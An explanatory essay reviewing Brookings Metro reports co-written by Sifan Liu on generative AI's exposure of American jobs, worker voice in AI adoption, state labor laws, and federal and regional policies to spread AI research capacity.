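# The policy proposals on generative AI and work by Sifan Liu and colleagues at Brookings Metro

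## The reports and the findings on which their proposals rest

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Sifan Liu, a data analyst, co-wrote two reports on how the United States should respond to generative AI. Both came from Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regional economies at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

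Muro, Jacobs and Liu published the earlier report, *Building AI cities*, in July 2023. They start from the clustering of AI research, companies and hiring in a few metro areas, and ask federal, state and local governments to spread that activity by paying for research institutes, computing power, training and regional industry clusters. Their funders were Microsoft, three foundations (Columbus, George Kaiser Family and Henry Hillman Family) and two regional groups, the Columbus Partnership and the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership. The Indiana group also appears in the report as a good example of regional strategy.

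Molly Kinder, Xavier de Souza Briggs, Mark Muro and Liu published the later report, *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, in October 2024. They want employers to adopt standards for introducing AI, workers to have more say in how that happens, and governments to develop policies that protect livelihoods, though they admit that nobody yet knows what the right policies are. They drew on a workshop with more than 30 experts. The report is part of a multi-year Brookings project that combines workers' own stories, data analysis and meetings to develop policy.

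Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA paid for the 2024 analysis, and OpenAI supplied the data. Three of those four funders sell AI or the chips that run it, and the data rate what OpenAI's own product can do. Companies in that position gain when people believe AI can do a great deal, which is a reason to look hard at how the estimates came about. (The OpenAI researchers published their rating rules in full, so anyone can.)

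Liu had left Brookings before either report appeared. According to a résumé from August 2023, Liu was a senior research analyst there from October 2016 to March 2021, then worked at the startup investor Techstars and at Amazon Web Services, and became a research consultant at the venture capital firm Index Ventures in May 2023. The acknowledgments in the 2023 report list Liu among "external colleagues." Liu and Muro had earlier written a 2021 Brookings paper on the geography of AI, to which the 2023 report is a companion. Neither report specifies Liu's share of the work, so credit for each proposal goes to all of its authors. Liu had no part in the later work. Kinder co-wrote a 2025 study of AI and employment with Martha Gimbel and others at the Budget Lab at Yale, and Liu's former colleagues wrote the detailed Brookings proposals of 2026 on training and income support.

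### From task ratings to exposed workers

The 2023 proposals are based on maps of AI activity, while the 2024 proposals are based on "exposure," the share of a job's tasks that generative AI could help do much faster, whether it assists or replaces the worker. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania devised this measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023).

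Eloundou and colleagues began with O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people do at work, which covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. They classified each task by whether a worker of average expertise could finish it in half the time or less, at equal quality, with help from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). A task is labeled E0 if the answer is no, E1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, and E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own files. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labeled the tasks separately. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who already worked on OpenAI's models. Eloundou and colleagues concede that these raters knew the technology well but knew little about many of the occupations.

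Kinder and colleagues use the midrange of three possible scores:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label. The half weight on E2 allows for the money and effort that the extra software would take. Leaving E2 out gives a low estimate, and counting it in full gives a high one. In their main occupation averages, Eloundou and colleagues also give tasks that O*NET lists as core to the job twice the weight of those it lists as supplemental.

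Take an invented occupation, the community grants officer, with ten invented tasks:

| Task | Kind | Label | Points earned | Points possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to applicants | Core | E1 | 2 | 2 |
| Summarize applications | Core | E1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check applications against past files | Core | E2 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep payment records | Core | E2 | 1 | 2 |
| Report on spending from the office database | Core | E2 | 1 | 2 |
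| Visit funded projects | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 |
| Translate leaflets | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule committee meetings | Supplemental | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set up rooms for events | Supplemental | E0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greet visitors | Supplemental | E0 | 0 | 1 |

The grants officer scores 8.5 points out of 16, or 53%. That is over the 50% mark, so every grants officer in the country counts as a worker who could see at least half of their tasks affected. The phrase "half of their tasks" is loose, because the 53% is a weighted score that lies between two cases. A chatbot alone would halve the time on three of the ten tasks, and a chatbot with extra software would do so on seven.

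The threshold also means that changing one label can remove a whole occupation from the national total. If the payment records task were relabeled E0, the grants officers' score would fall to 47% and none of them would be counted. Human raters and GPT-4 often disagreed about labels, choosing the same one about 66% of the time.

### Who is exposed

Kinder and colleagues added up workers across occupations and found that more than 30% of American workers are in occupations at or above the 50% mark, and some 85% are in occupations at or above 10%. (The same sum over the jobs in one county or metro area gives a local figure.) Eloundou and colleagues used the same midrange formula and got lower figures, 19% and 80%. The difference probably comes from the raters. Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as their main results, whereas Kinder and colleagues cite GPT-4's ratings for at least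 some of theirs, and GPT-4's ratings were higher, with an average occupation score of 0.34 against 0.30 for the human ratings.

Women are more exposed than men. Kinder and colleagues write that 36% of female workers and 25% of male workers are in occupations where generative AI "could save 50% of the time on tasks." They don't say how many of the tasks, but presumably they mean the same 50% threshold as before, since the two figures average about 30%, which fits the result for all workers.

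Earlier workplace technology mostly took over routine work in middle-wage and some low-wage jobs. By contrast, these scores are high for computing, engineering, business and finance, law, and office work, and low for manual jobs. Nurses and elementary school teachers fall in between, with large time savings possible on about a third of their tasks. A nurse could keep records faster, for example, but would still have to put in an IV by hand. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, among them roofers' helpers, dishwashers and stonemasons. Kinder and colleagues add that the most exposed industries are among the least unionized, which they call the "great mismatch."

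These exposure ratings don't separate automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, from augmentation, where it helps the worker do the task. Kinder and colleagues therefore ran a second test using another set of OpenAI ratings, which estimate how likely GPT-4 is to complete a task with no human oversight. They classed tasks that rated high on both measures as "more likely to automate." Five sectors scored high on both. Office and administrative support stands out for its size, with nearly 19 million workers, most of them women, in jobs such as bookkeeper, legal secretary, bank teller and payroll clerk. That figure is the sector's total employment, not a forecast of job losses. Clerical jobs have long given women without a college degree stable work at decent pay, which is why clerical workers figure so heavily in the report's argument.

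The second test has weaker support than the first. In *What can we learn from AI exposure*, Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Daniel Rock, one of the four researchers who developed the original measure. Rock described a five-point rating of whether a model could do a task with no person involved. He called the rating experimental and said, "I don't love those scores, to be honest."

### Why a score cannot pick a policy

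Kinder and colleagues list the weaknesses of their estimates. The scores overstate the effect on jobs because they leave out whatever slows adoption in a real workplace, such as legal risk, privacy or customers who want to deal with a person. They can also understate the effect. A fashion model scores low because a chatbot can't wear costumes or pose as directed, but a retailer can generate pictures of a model who doesn't exist and skip the photo shoot, so the job could disappear without AI doing any of its listed tasks. The scores also leave out job quality and any new occupations that AI might create.

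Even a perfect exposure score would not settle the policy question, because when AI makes workers faster, firms may employ fewer of them or more. Suppose AI cuts the time it takes to run a payroll by 40% (the figures are again invented). A firm with ten clerks and the same clients now needs six clerks. If the lower cost brings in two-thirds more clients, it needs all ten. In the first case, four people need another job, or an income while they look for one. In the second, the clerks may need some training, or nothing. Their exposure scores are the same in both cases. Something like the second case has happened before. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that bank teller jobs grew in branches with cash machines, though tellers had to learn different work.

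One clerk who loses a job may have savings and skills that other employers want, while another has neither. Researchers now measure these resources separately from exposure, as "adaptive capacity." Rock thinks exposure shows where work could change and was never meant to predict wages or employment.

The choice of measure also matters. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven sets of exposure predictions and finds that they vary markedly with their makers' assumptions. A 2026 Brookings review notes a disagreement directly relevant to the clerical workers, which is that several office occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI. Either the tools haven't reached those offices yet or the ratings were too high, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

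Finally, the ratings are old and describe GPT-4 and the add-ons people could imagine in 2023. Raters had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and, without extra software, had no information about the past year. Today's models far exceed both limits. Rock said in the interview that the ratings need redoing when models gain qualitatively new capabilities, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had probably met that condition. The 30% figure is best read as an estimate for 2023–24, and new ratings would very likely produce a higher one.

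### What has happened to exposed jobs

The ratings are old, but they have turned out to track differences in employment growth. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) matched GPT-4's midrange scores to ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% from November 2022, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%.

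Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among older workers. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them; the number leaving changed little. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment has held steady or grown where people use it to complement their own work. This supports Kinder and colleagues' decision to test for automation separately.

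Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. Other economists attribute the gap to rising interest rates because job postings in exposed occupations were already falling in 2022. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, so interest rates probably don't explain all of it.

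Unemployment figures are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to check whether new graduates were struggling in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among new graduates did not rise significantly, either against earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result. Both findings can be true, because a graduate whom no software firm will hire may find work in a shop. That graduate is then missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

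Evidence from France looks more like the payroll data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while firms that use AI heavily employed about as many people overall as other firms. If the change comes first in hiring, a rule that protects people from dismissal would miss most of those affected so far, because they were never hired.

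## Giving workers a say in how AI is deployed

Managers choose which tasks to hand to AI and what happens to the people who used to do them, so two firms whose jobs are equally exposed to AI can treat their staff very differently. Kinder and colleagues therefore make employers' conduct their first priority and workers' influence over employers their second priority.

### A standard for employers

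Most organizations use AI tools that someone else built. Kinder and colleagues call such an organization an "employer-deployer," and the term covers a hospital or a city government as well as a bank. People broadly agree on what a good employer does about pay, training and job security. In 2024 there was no equivalent standard for bringing generative AI into a workplace, and Kinder and colleagues suggest four things it could ask of an employer:

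- assess the risks and opportunities;
- set goals that put workers' fortunes and abilities at the center;
- involve workers in designing and introducing the AI, and share the rewards with them;
- support people who have to move to other work because demand for their skills has fallen.

Under this standard, the payroll firm in the earlier example would work out, before buying AI software, that it might soon need only six of its ten clerks. It would ask the clerks where the software is likely to go wrong, agree with them on how to divide the savings, and prepare some of them for other jobs. But none of the standard's four parts specifies how many clerks stay, or who decides if clerks and managers disagree.

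Existing efforts to give workers a say are voluntary. A task force at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, produced *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, a structured set of questions that employers and workers can use to assess risks and look for solutions. In 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, announced a partnership to educate workers about AI, bring their views into its development and promote policies that favor them. The partnership gives unions a hearing at a company that builds AI, but not at the thousands of companies that buy it.

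Kinder and colleagues defend voluntary action as a way to try out standards that regulators could later adopt. They also think consulting workers makes business sense, since workers know things about their jobs that managers don't, and most people have been through a software rollout that went badly. But they describe a "gold rush" in which investors and competitors push companies to cut labor costs. If consulting workers reliably paid for itself, that pressure should already have made it common. Either managers underestimate its value or it is less profitable than its advocates think, and a voluntary code helps only if managers are underestimating it.

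Such codes have shown little sign of restraining anyone so far. In Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), Briggs writes that ordinary organizational friction, rather than regulation, workers' bargaining power or pro-worker design, has mostly held back job disruption.

### The great mismatch

A union can force an employer to negotiate, but few of the workers most exposed to AI have one. The membership rates that Kinder and colleagues use match those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2024). The Bureau also counts workers whom unions represent, a slightly larger group that includes nonmembers covered by a union contract.

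| Share of workers | Members, 2023 | Represented, 2023 | Members, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| Private sector | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Government | 32.5% | 36.0% | 32.9% |

Kinder and colleagues write that unions "represent" only 1% of finance workers, but 1% is the membership rate. The error does not affect their argument. The 2025 column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), and its figures are not strictly comparable because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.

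The mismatch between exposure to generative AI and union membership is not consistent across occupations. In 2023 the membership rate was 3.8% in computing and mathematical occupations, which fits the pattern. But it was 8.8% in office and administrative support, well above the private-sector average, probably because many clerks work for governments. In restaurants and bars, where generative AI can do little of the work, it was 1.4%. Unions are scarce across most of the American private sector, and the low membership in exposed industries mostly reflects that. Even so, more than nine in ten clerks don't belong to a union.

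These workers have little other organized support. Kinder and colleagues point out that legal secretaries have had no campaign like the "Fight for 15," which changed the politics of the minimum wage, and that bookkeepers have no group like the National Domestic Workers Alliance. They see some hope because AI now threatens people with higher pay and status, who may organize.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

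Kinder and colleagues' preferred model is the contract the Writers Guild of America won from the major studios after a long strike in 2023. They call its limits on generative AI the first of their kind in any collective bargaining agreement. The guild accepted the technology in principle and assumed it would keep improving. In return, it won a say in how studios use AI, along with protections for pay, employment levels and intellectual property.

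The contract did not count anything AI wrote as literary material, so a studio could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require them to. The studio also had to tell writers when material it gave them came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to challenge such training.

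The writers bargained with all the major studios at once, which is rare in the United States. Under such "sectoral bargaining", employers don't have to fear that a rival will refuse the same terms and undercut them. But it requires a union that can stop work across an industry. In 2023, 12.1% of workers in film and sound recording belonged to a union, ten times the rate in finance. Bookkeepers are spread across every industry, and an employer whose bookkeepers walked out could hire others or buy the software sooner.

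The terms would also be hard to transfer, because payroll clerks don't have credits to defend as screenwriters do. A contract for clerks would have to deal directly with staffing, retraining and shares of the savings, and employers have more to lose on those issues.

### Routes for workers without a union

Kinder and colleagues look for other institutions that could give workers influence, and they ask for experiments with all of them.

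**Sectoral councils.** A state or city government can create a council with a say over a whole industry. A 2023 California law set up a Fast Food Council, on which representatives of industry and labor set working conditions and standards. Few fast food workers belong to unions, so the council gives them a voice they could hardly have won by striking. An AI council for banking or insurance could work the same way. Clerical workers would be harder to cover because they share an occupation rather than an industry. Councils for hospitals and retailers would each cover some payroll clerks, but most would have no council.

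Los Angeles tried a more modest approach during the pandemic with public health councils, which brought together frontline workers in industries where COVID-19 was spreading fast. These workers could meet with management, check that the workplace was following the rules and report problems directly to health officials. They could help enforce rules but not write them, so the value of this model depends on the rules that already exist, and in 2024 hardly any covered AI at work.

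In much of Europe, employees elect a works council inside their own company, and the employer has to inform and consult it. Kinder and colleagues mention the model only briefly, but Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions with more than 20 million workers, describes it more fully in a podcast conversation with Kinder, *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025). According to that conversation, a German works council is entitled to information about new technology and help understanding it, and can ultimately block its introduction. The United States has no such institution, so Congress would have to create one. Some of the opposition would come from labor. Hoffman rejects any alternative to unions on this issue, including the technology committees proposed by some, and wants fewer legal obstacles to bargaining.

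A government that buys software or awards grants can require the recipient to consult its workers about AI. This needs no new institution and can reach companies without a union. It doesn't reach companies that don't seek public money, and those that do may treat consultation as a formality. How much power workers gain depends on how the requirement is worded and whether anyone checks compliance. In 2026, Briggs was still urging governments to use their "immense buying power" this way.

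Government employs about one in seven American workers, 80% of them at state or local level, and nearly a third of government workers are union members. Public agencies could therefore act as model employers by negotiating over AI with existing unions and showing private employers how to do it. But a new administration can reverse the policy. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to ignore contracts and bargaining rights covering nearly a million workers, according to Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026). State and local governments, where union membership is higher, are now better candidates for this approach.

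### Notice and consultation

Hoffman's own proposals start with telling workers about a planned AI system roughly three months before it arrives, so that they can assess it and raise objections. When Hoffman suggested that figure at the World Economic Forum, a German employer on the same panel replied that her company could never give its works council so little notice.

Hoffman adds consultation and a financial cost for dismissing people, because notice alone gives workers time but no leverage. She thinks European employers are slower to cut jobs because they have to give notice, pay severance and usually consult first. She would also consider tax incentives for companies that retrain staff for jobs that exist inside the company. Her confidence in bargaining goes back to her first job, on a lathe in a jet engine factory. She welcomed computer-controlled machines there because the union was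 strong enough to protect people from displacement, and in the early 1980s she helped negotiate the union's first clause on new technology.

Employers object, with some reason, that all of this slows down useful technology. Hoffman praises a Finnish bank where the union and management spent a year preparing staff for AI through training and workshops, and everyone was happy with how it went. But AI models improve so quickly that a system could be out of date after a year of consultation. Customers also lose something if a tool that works is delayed.

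Hoffman replies that German works councils almost never use their power to block technology, because their members want it to succeed. She adds that workers who feel secure suggest better uses for it than managers do. This is a union leader's testimony, and the rarity of vetoes is weak evidence that the power does little harm, because employers may drop any plan they expect the council to reject.

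Better evidence comes from a related practice, giving workers seats on company boards. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in German law to study its effects. The law had required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. From August 1994, it exempted newly incorporated ones with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep the arrangement. Companies incorporated on either side of that date were otherwise much alike, so comparing them comes close to an experiment.

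The older companies had more capital, whereas they should have had less if worker power deterred investment. They also outsourced less, and they didn't pay higher wages than comparable firms. Jäger and colleagues found no clear effect on profits.

These results weaken the objection more than they support the business case. Giving workers a formal role did not stop companies from investing in equipment, but it didn't make them noticeably more profitable either. Owners can also outvote workers who hold a third of the seats, whereas a works council may hold a veto. The companies in the study were not installing generative AI, and it is still unclear whether consultation leads to better uses of it.

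A less discussed problem is that works councils and unions answer to people who already have jobs, while the losses so far fall mainly on young people whom employers never hired. The ten payroll clerks could reach a fair agreement under which the firm dismisses nobody but stops recruiting, and each of them would have good reason to vote for it.

### What states have enacted

In 2024, Kinder and colleagues found no state or federal law on automation that was ready to copy. There are now several, most of them in California. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the last of a group of AI bills that unions had backed. Unions won seven of the nine bills they had campaigned for, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

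Senate Bill 947 is the most important for workers in general. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The employer must then also notify workers and give them access to data, and all of this applies from July 1, 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Johnson talked to a worker who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, where software scores her empathy and has trouble with her hoarse voice. Under the new law, a manager could not fire someone like her based on that score alone. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance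 costs and possible penalties.

Other new laws reserve particular work for people. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals, one that prevents California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and one that requires public school employees to be human. Another gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking, which should preserve some call center jobs.

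Elsewhere the rules are narrower. Illinois passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and Oregon has barred companies from advertising AI products as nurses. Briggs notes that several states have followed a 2024 California law requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether an insurer pays for treatment. Many of these measures aim mainly to protect the public, and they cover few of the occupations most exposed to AI. Rules requiring employers to assess the effects of automation before introducing it were still bills when Briggs wrote in June 2026.

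Workers have mostly gained a guarantee that a human decides, and much less of a say beforehand. The two clearest attempts to give them that say in California both failed. An earlier version of SB 947 would have made employers tell workers in advance about automated decision systems, HR Dive reported. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, partly because it overlapped with new state privacy rules that already covered notice and opt-outs, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. A committee analysis in the California Assembly described SB 947 as the narrower bill. In 2026, Newsom vetoed a requirement that public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members, according to Merchant (2026) in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. That requirement was about the mildest form of the model-employer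 idea, and it failed in a state with strong public unions and a governor who wanted their support.

The same unions did win protections for millions of nonunion workers, because SB 947 also covers workplaces without a union. They won them by lobbying and warning Newsom that the bills would affect their support for any presidential run. Kinder and colleagues focused mostly on bargaining and councils, but so far legislation has extended union influence much further into nonunion workplaces. Contracts have spread more slowly, and Briggs could still point to only a few that protect creative work from AI. The best known was the Hollywood writers' contract of 2023.

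## Spreading AI capacity to more regions

The worker protections discussed so far apply where employers use AI, while the 2023 report *Building AI cities* is about where companies and universities develop it. Using job postings collected by the data firm Lightcast, Muro and colleagues found that the San Francisco, San Jose, New York, Los Angeles, Boston and Seattle metro areas accounted for 47% of the country's generative AI postings over ten months. The wider AI industry was also concentrated. In 2021, San Francisco and San Jose alone had about a quarter of the nation's AI conference papers, patents and companies.

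Early hubs tend to keep their lead because engineers and employers locate near each other, and investors follow both. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues traced 29 disruptive technologies and found that the lower-skilled jobs gradually spread to other places, while the most valuable work stayed concentrated. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* describes research by the same group finding that a technology like AI can take around 50 years to spread fully.

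### Should government intervene?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the spread of AI capacity to markets. People who work near each other swap ideas and change jobs easily, so moving research money to weaker regions could reduce innovation overall. And if technologies spread as they mature, regional gaps will narrow somewhat without intervention.

Muro and colleagues reply that what spreads on its own is mostly lower-quality jobs. Concentration pushes up house prices in the hubs and drains talent from everywhere else. They also think concentration narrows the uses of AI, because many good uses will come from industries such as farming and logistics, whose centers are far from San Francisco.

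Their historical evidence comes from the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, who studied federal technology spending during the Space Race. According to Muro and colleagues, this public research earned society a return of more than 20% and permanently changed where high-tech industry is located. That is good evidence that federal spending can move an industry and be worth the money. But the argument about clusters depends on whether a dollar does more good in a new region than in an existing hub, and a 20% return would be disappointing if the same research near a hub would have earned 30%.

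Liu and colleagues propose spreading AI capacity through research, computing power and data, talent, and industry clusters. They want the federal government to supply most of the money, and states and regions to work out what suits their own industries.

### Research

The main federal tool for spreading research is a network of National AI Research Institutes, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding in 2020. A university leads each institute, usually with partners elsewhere, and gets $4 million to $5 million a year for four or five years to work on a theme such as farming or education. By July 2023 there were 19 institutes, with nearly $500 million in total funding and links to 37 states. Seven more were on the way, and Muro and colleagues thought the effort could reasonably double within five years.

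They also wanted Congress to spend $8 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year (FY) 2024, up from about $1 billion in FY 2020. The figure comes from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an independent body that Congress created in 2018. Muro and colleagues write that the commission's plan to double spending every year would raise it from $1 billion in FY 2020 to $32 billion in FY 2026, but six doublings of $1 billion make $64 billion. The error began in the commission's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), which also starts the doubling from FY 2020. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists yearly amounts starting with $2 billion in FY 2022, which makes $8 billion the right figure for FY 2024.

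Actual spending barely moved:

| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Nondefense AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (president's request) |

The 2023 figure comes from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The later figures come from NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), after subtracting funding for the War Department and its research agency DARPA. All the figures include projects that are only partly about AI. Muro and colleagues wrote that FY 2023 funding fell "far short" of $4 billion. That is fair if one counts only programs mainly about AI (about $2 billion), but too harsh on the broader count.

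Private AI investment in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, far more than the few billion the federal government might add. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, argues that the two kinds of spending complement each other, because companies mostly pay for late-stage work they can sell, whereas public money supports early ideas that benefit many others. This argument supports more research anywhere, though, and would hold just as well if all the money went to Stanford. The case for spreading AI capacity to more regions also needs the institutes, or something like them, to direct where the money goes.

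The institutes still exist but have not grown as hoped. They received $118.5 million in FY 2023 and $69 million in FY 2024, and the Biden administration requested $72.3 million for FY 2025. Most of the drop came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. Awards last several years, so some of the drop may be due to their timing. In May 2026 the White House still listed the institutes among its important AI investments.

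The Trump administration's request for FY 2026 was a bigger threat. It would have cut NSF's budget by more than half, although AI was one of three activities the administration meant to prioritize, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Funding for NSF's core AI research would have fallen by a quarter, from $549 million to $412 million. Congress rejected the request and gave the agency $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. Federal AI research has probably escaped the worst of the cuts, but it is still far from the commission's path.

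Regions have raised research money in other ways. In Indiana, the Lilly Endowment, a foundation, helped pay for AnalytiXIN, which puts AI researchers from three universities to work on local industries' problems. In Alabama, eight colleges and universities joined three cities and a data center company to form a shared AI center.

### Computing power and data

Large AI experiments need more chips than most universities can afford, so a university may hire a good AI researcher but lack the computing power for that person's work. Muro and colleagues recommend the National AI Research Resource, a shared national facility that would give researchers computing time, datasets, testing tools and technical help. A federal task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

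That sum is small next to private spending, and Muro and colleagues call it "quite modest," but it averages about $430 million a year, nearly four-fifths of what NSF spent on core AI research in FY 2024. An agency couldn't cover that from its existing budget without giving up most of its other AI work, so the full version depends on new money from Congress. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024, using computing time and data that federal agencies and companies contributed.

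Some places have already started building AI capacity. The University of Florida obtained a powerful AI computer through a $70 million partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and Chris Malachowsky, a Florida graduate who co-founded the company. The university then began to teach AI in every department and made courses available to nearby schools, colleges and businesses. Muro and colleagues admire the deal but admit that it depended on a lucky personal connection, and few universities have a similar one. A state government can do something similar with public money. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a $400 million AI research center for a group of seven universities, according to MultiState's *States Pursue AI for Economic and Workforce Development*.

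It can be easier for a region to supply data than chips. AnalytiXIN has been building a platform that links clinical and genetic records from consenting patients. Its partners include the drug company Eli Lilly and Indiana's largest health system, and a researcher in San Francisco would have no obvious way to build the same resource.

### Talent and industry clusters

Muro and colleagues want Congress to fully fund the science scholarships and traineeships in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and to make permanent a program of job-training grants called the Good Jobs Challenge. Pittsburgh is an example of how a region can use such money. Its AI and robotics training was mostly in the city and at its top universities, and it used part of a federal grant to extend that training to rural residents and others who had been left out.

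Training alone can backfire. If a region produces AI engineers but has no one to employ them, it may pay for their education only to lose them to places like San Francisco. The plan's last tool, industry clusters, is therefore very important. A cluster is a group of related companies, colleges and suppliers in one area. Federal programs support clusters through competitions in which regional coalitions submit joint plans and the winners get several years of funding.

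Georgia's AI manufacturing project is the fullest example. It won $65 million from the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, a competition run by the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration, and it combines all four levers:

- Georgia Tech builds a pilot facility where researchers and companies can test AI on manufacturing equipment.
- The facility gives firms access to systems they could not easily try out themselves.
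- The state's technical colleges and Spelman College, a historically Black women's college, train people to work with these systems.
- The state's minority business agency helps smaller and underserved firms take part, and the whole effort serves industries Georgia already has, such as batteries, food, semiconductors and defense.

A food company could, for example, try an AI inspection system at the pilot facility before buying one, then hire a technician from a nearby technical college to run it. The company spends less on the trial, the technician gets a job without leaving Georgia, and the researchers learn what goes wrong on a real production line.

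The design is sensible, but the project had barely started in 2023, so Muro and colleagues could praise Georgia only for winning the grant. They even argue that a losing bid is worthwhile if it gets local leaders to agree on a strategy. That might have happened in Louisville, whose plan for AI in health care was a finalist but did not win. The useful test is whether Georgia's manufacturers come to use more AI, and provide more or better jobs, than similar manufacturers elsewhere. The job gains are not guaranteed, since one stated purpose of the project is to speed up automation.

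Two newer programs were supposed to repeat this approach on a larger scale. One of them, NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, has done fairly well. Congress set aside $200 million for it in FY 2026, according to Brookings' *NSF Engines to expand regional innovation hubs with new funding*, and NSF has chosen a second group of 12 Engines across 20 states. But not all the Engines are AI projects. One in Alabama and Tennessee will turn crops into materials for cars, buildings and packaging. AI was a theme in only 88 of the more than 600 early proposals. Brookings Metro is now studying what the Engines achieve, with NSF funding.

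The Commerce Department's Tech Hubs program has had more trouble. The CHIPS Act authorized 20 hubs, and the first group received an average of $42 million each over five years. In May 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew $210 million that the Biden administration had awarded to six more hubs that January, and promised a new competition. A coalition can spend a year or more preparing a bid, so it loses that time as well as the money when its award is canceled.

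The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included workforce training, research and centers where companies could test AI tools, all close to what Muro and colleagues had proposed. Brookings found later that year that staff cuts and furloughs had stalled many of the plan's useful items.

### Different advice for different places

In July 2025, Muro and Shriya Methkupally updated the map in Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy*. They compared 195 metro areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (how much local organizations use AI), and sorted the metros into six tiers.

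| Tier | Metro areas | Position | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | Far ahead on everything | Support small tech companies, keep attracting immigrants, consider help for displaced workers |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on everything | Develop clusters, affordable computing and tech education |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two of the three | Same as for Star Hubs |
| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one | Build on that strength and turn research into products |
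| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three | Teach AI literacy and demonstrate everyday uses |
| Others | 43 | Behind on several | Same as for Nascent Adopters |

Muro and Methkupally see a welcome but modest spread of AI activity. The Bay Area had 13% of AI job postings, and 30 metro areas had two-thirds of them. The 2023 figures covered only generative AI postings, so comparing them with these can't show whether concentration has fallen. The case for intervening is also more cautious than in 2023. They write that weak AI development in too many places could "possibly" hold back the nation's progress.

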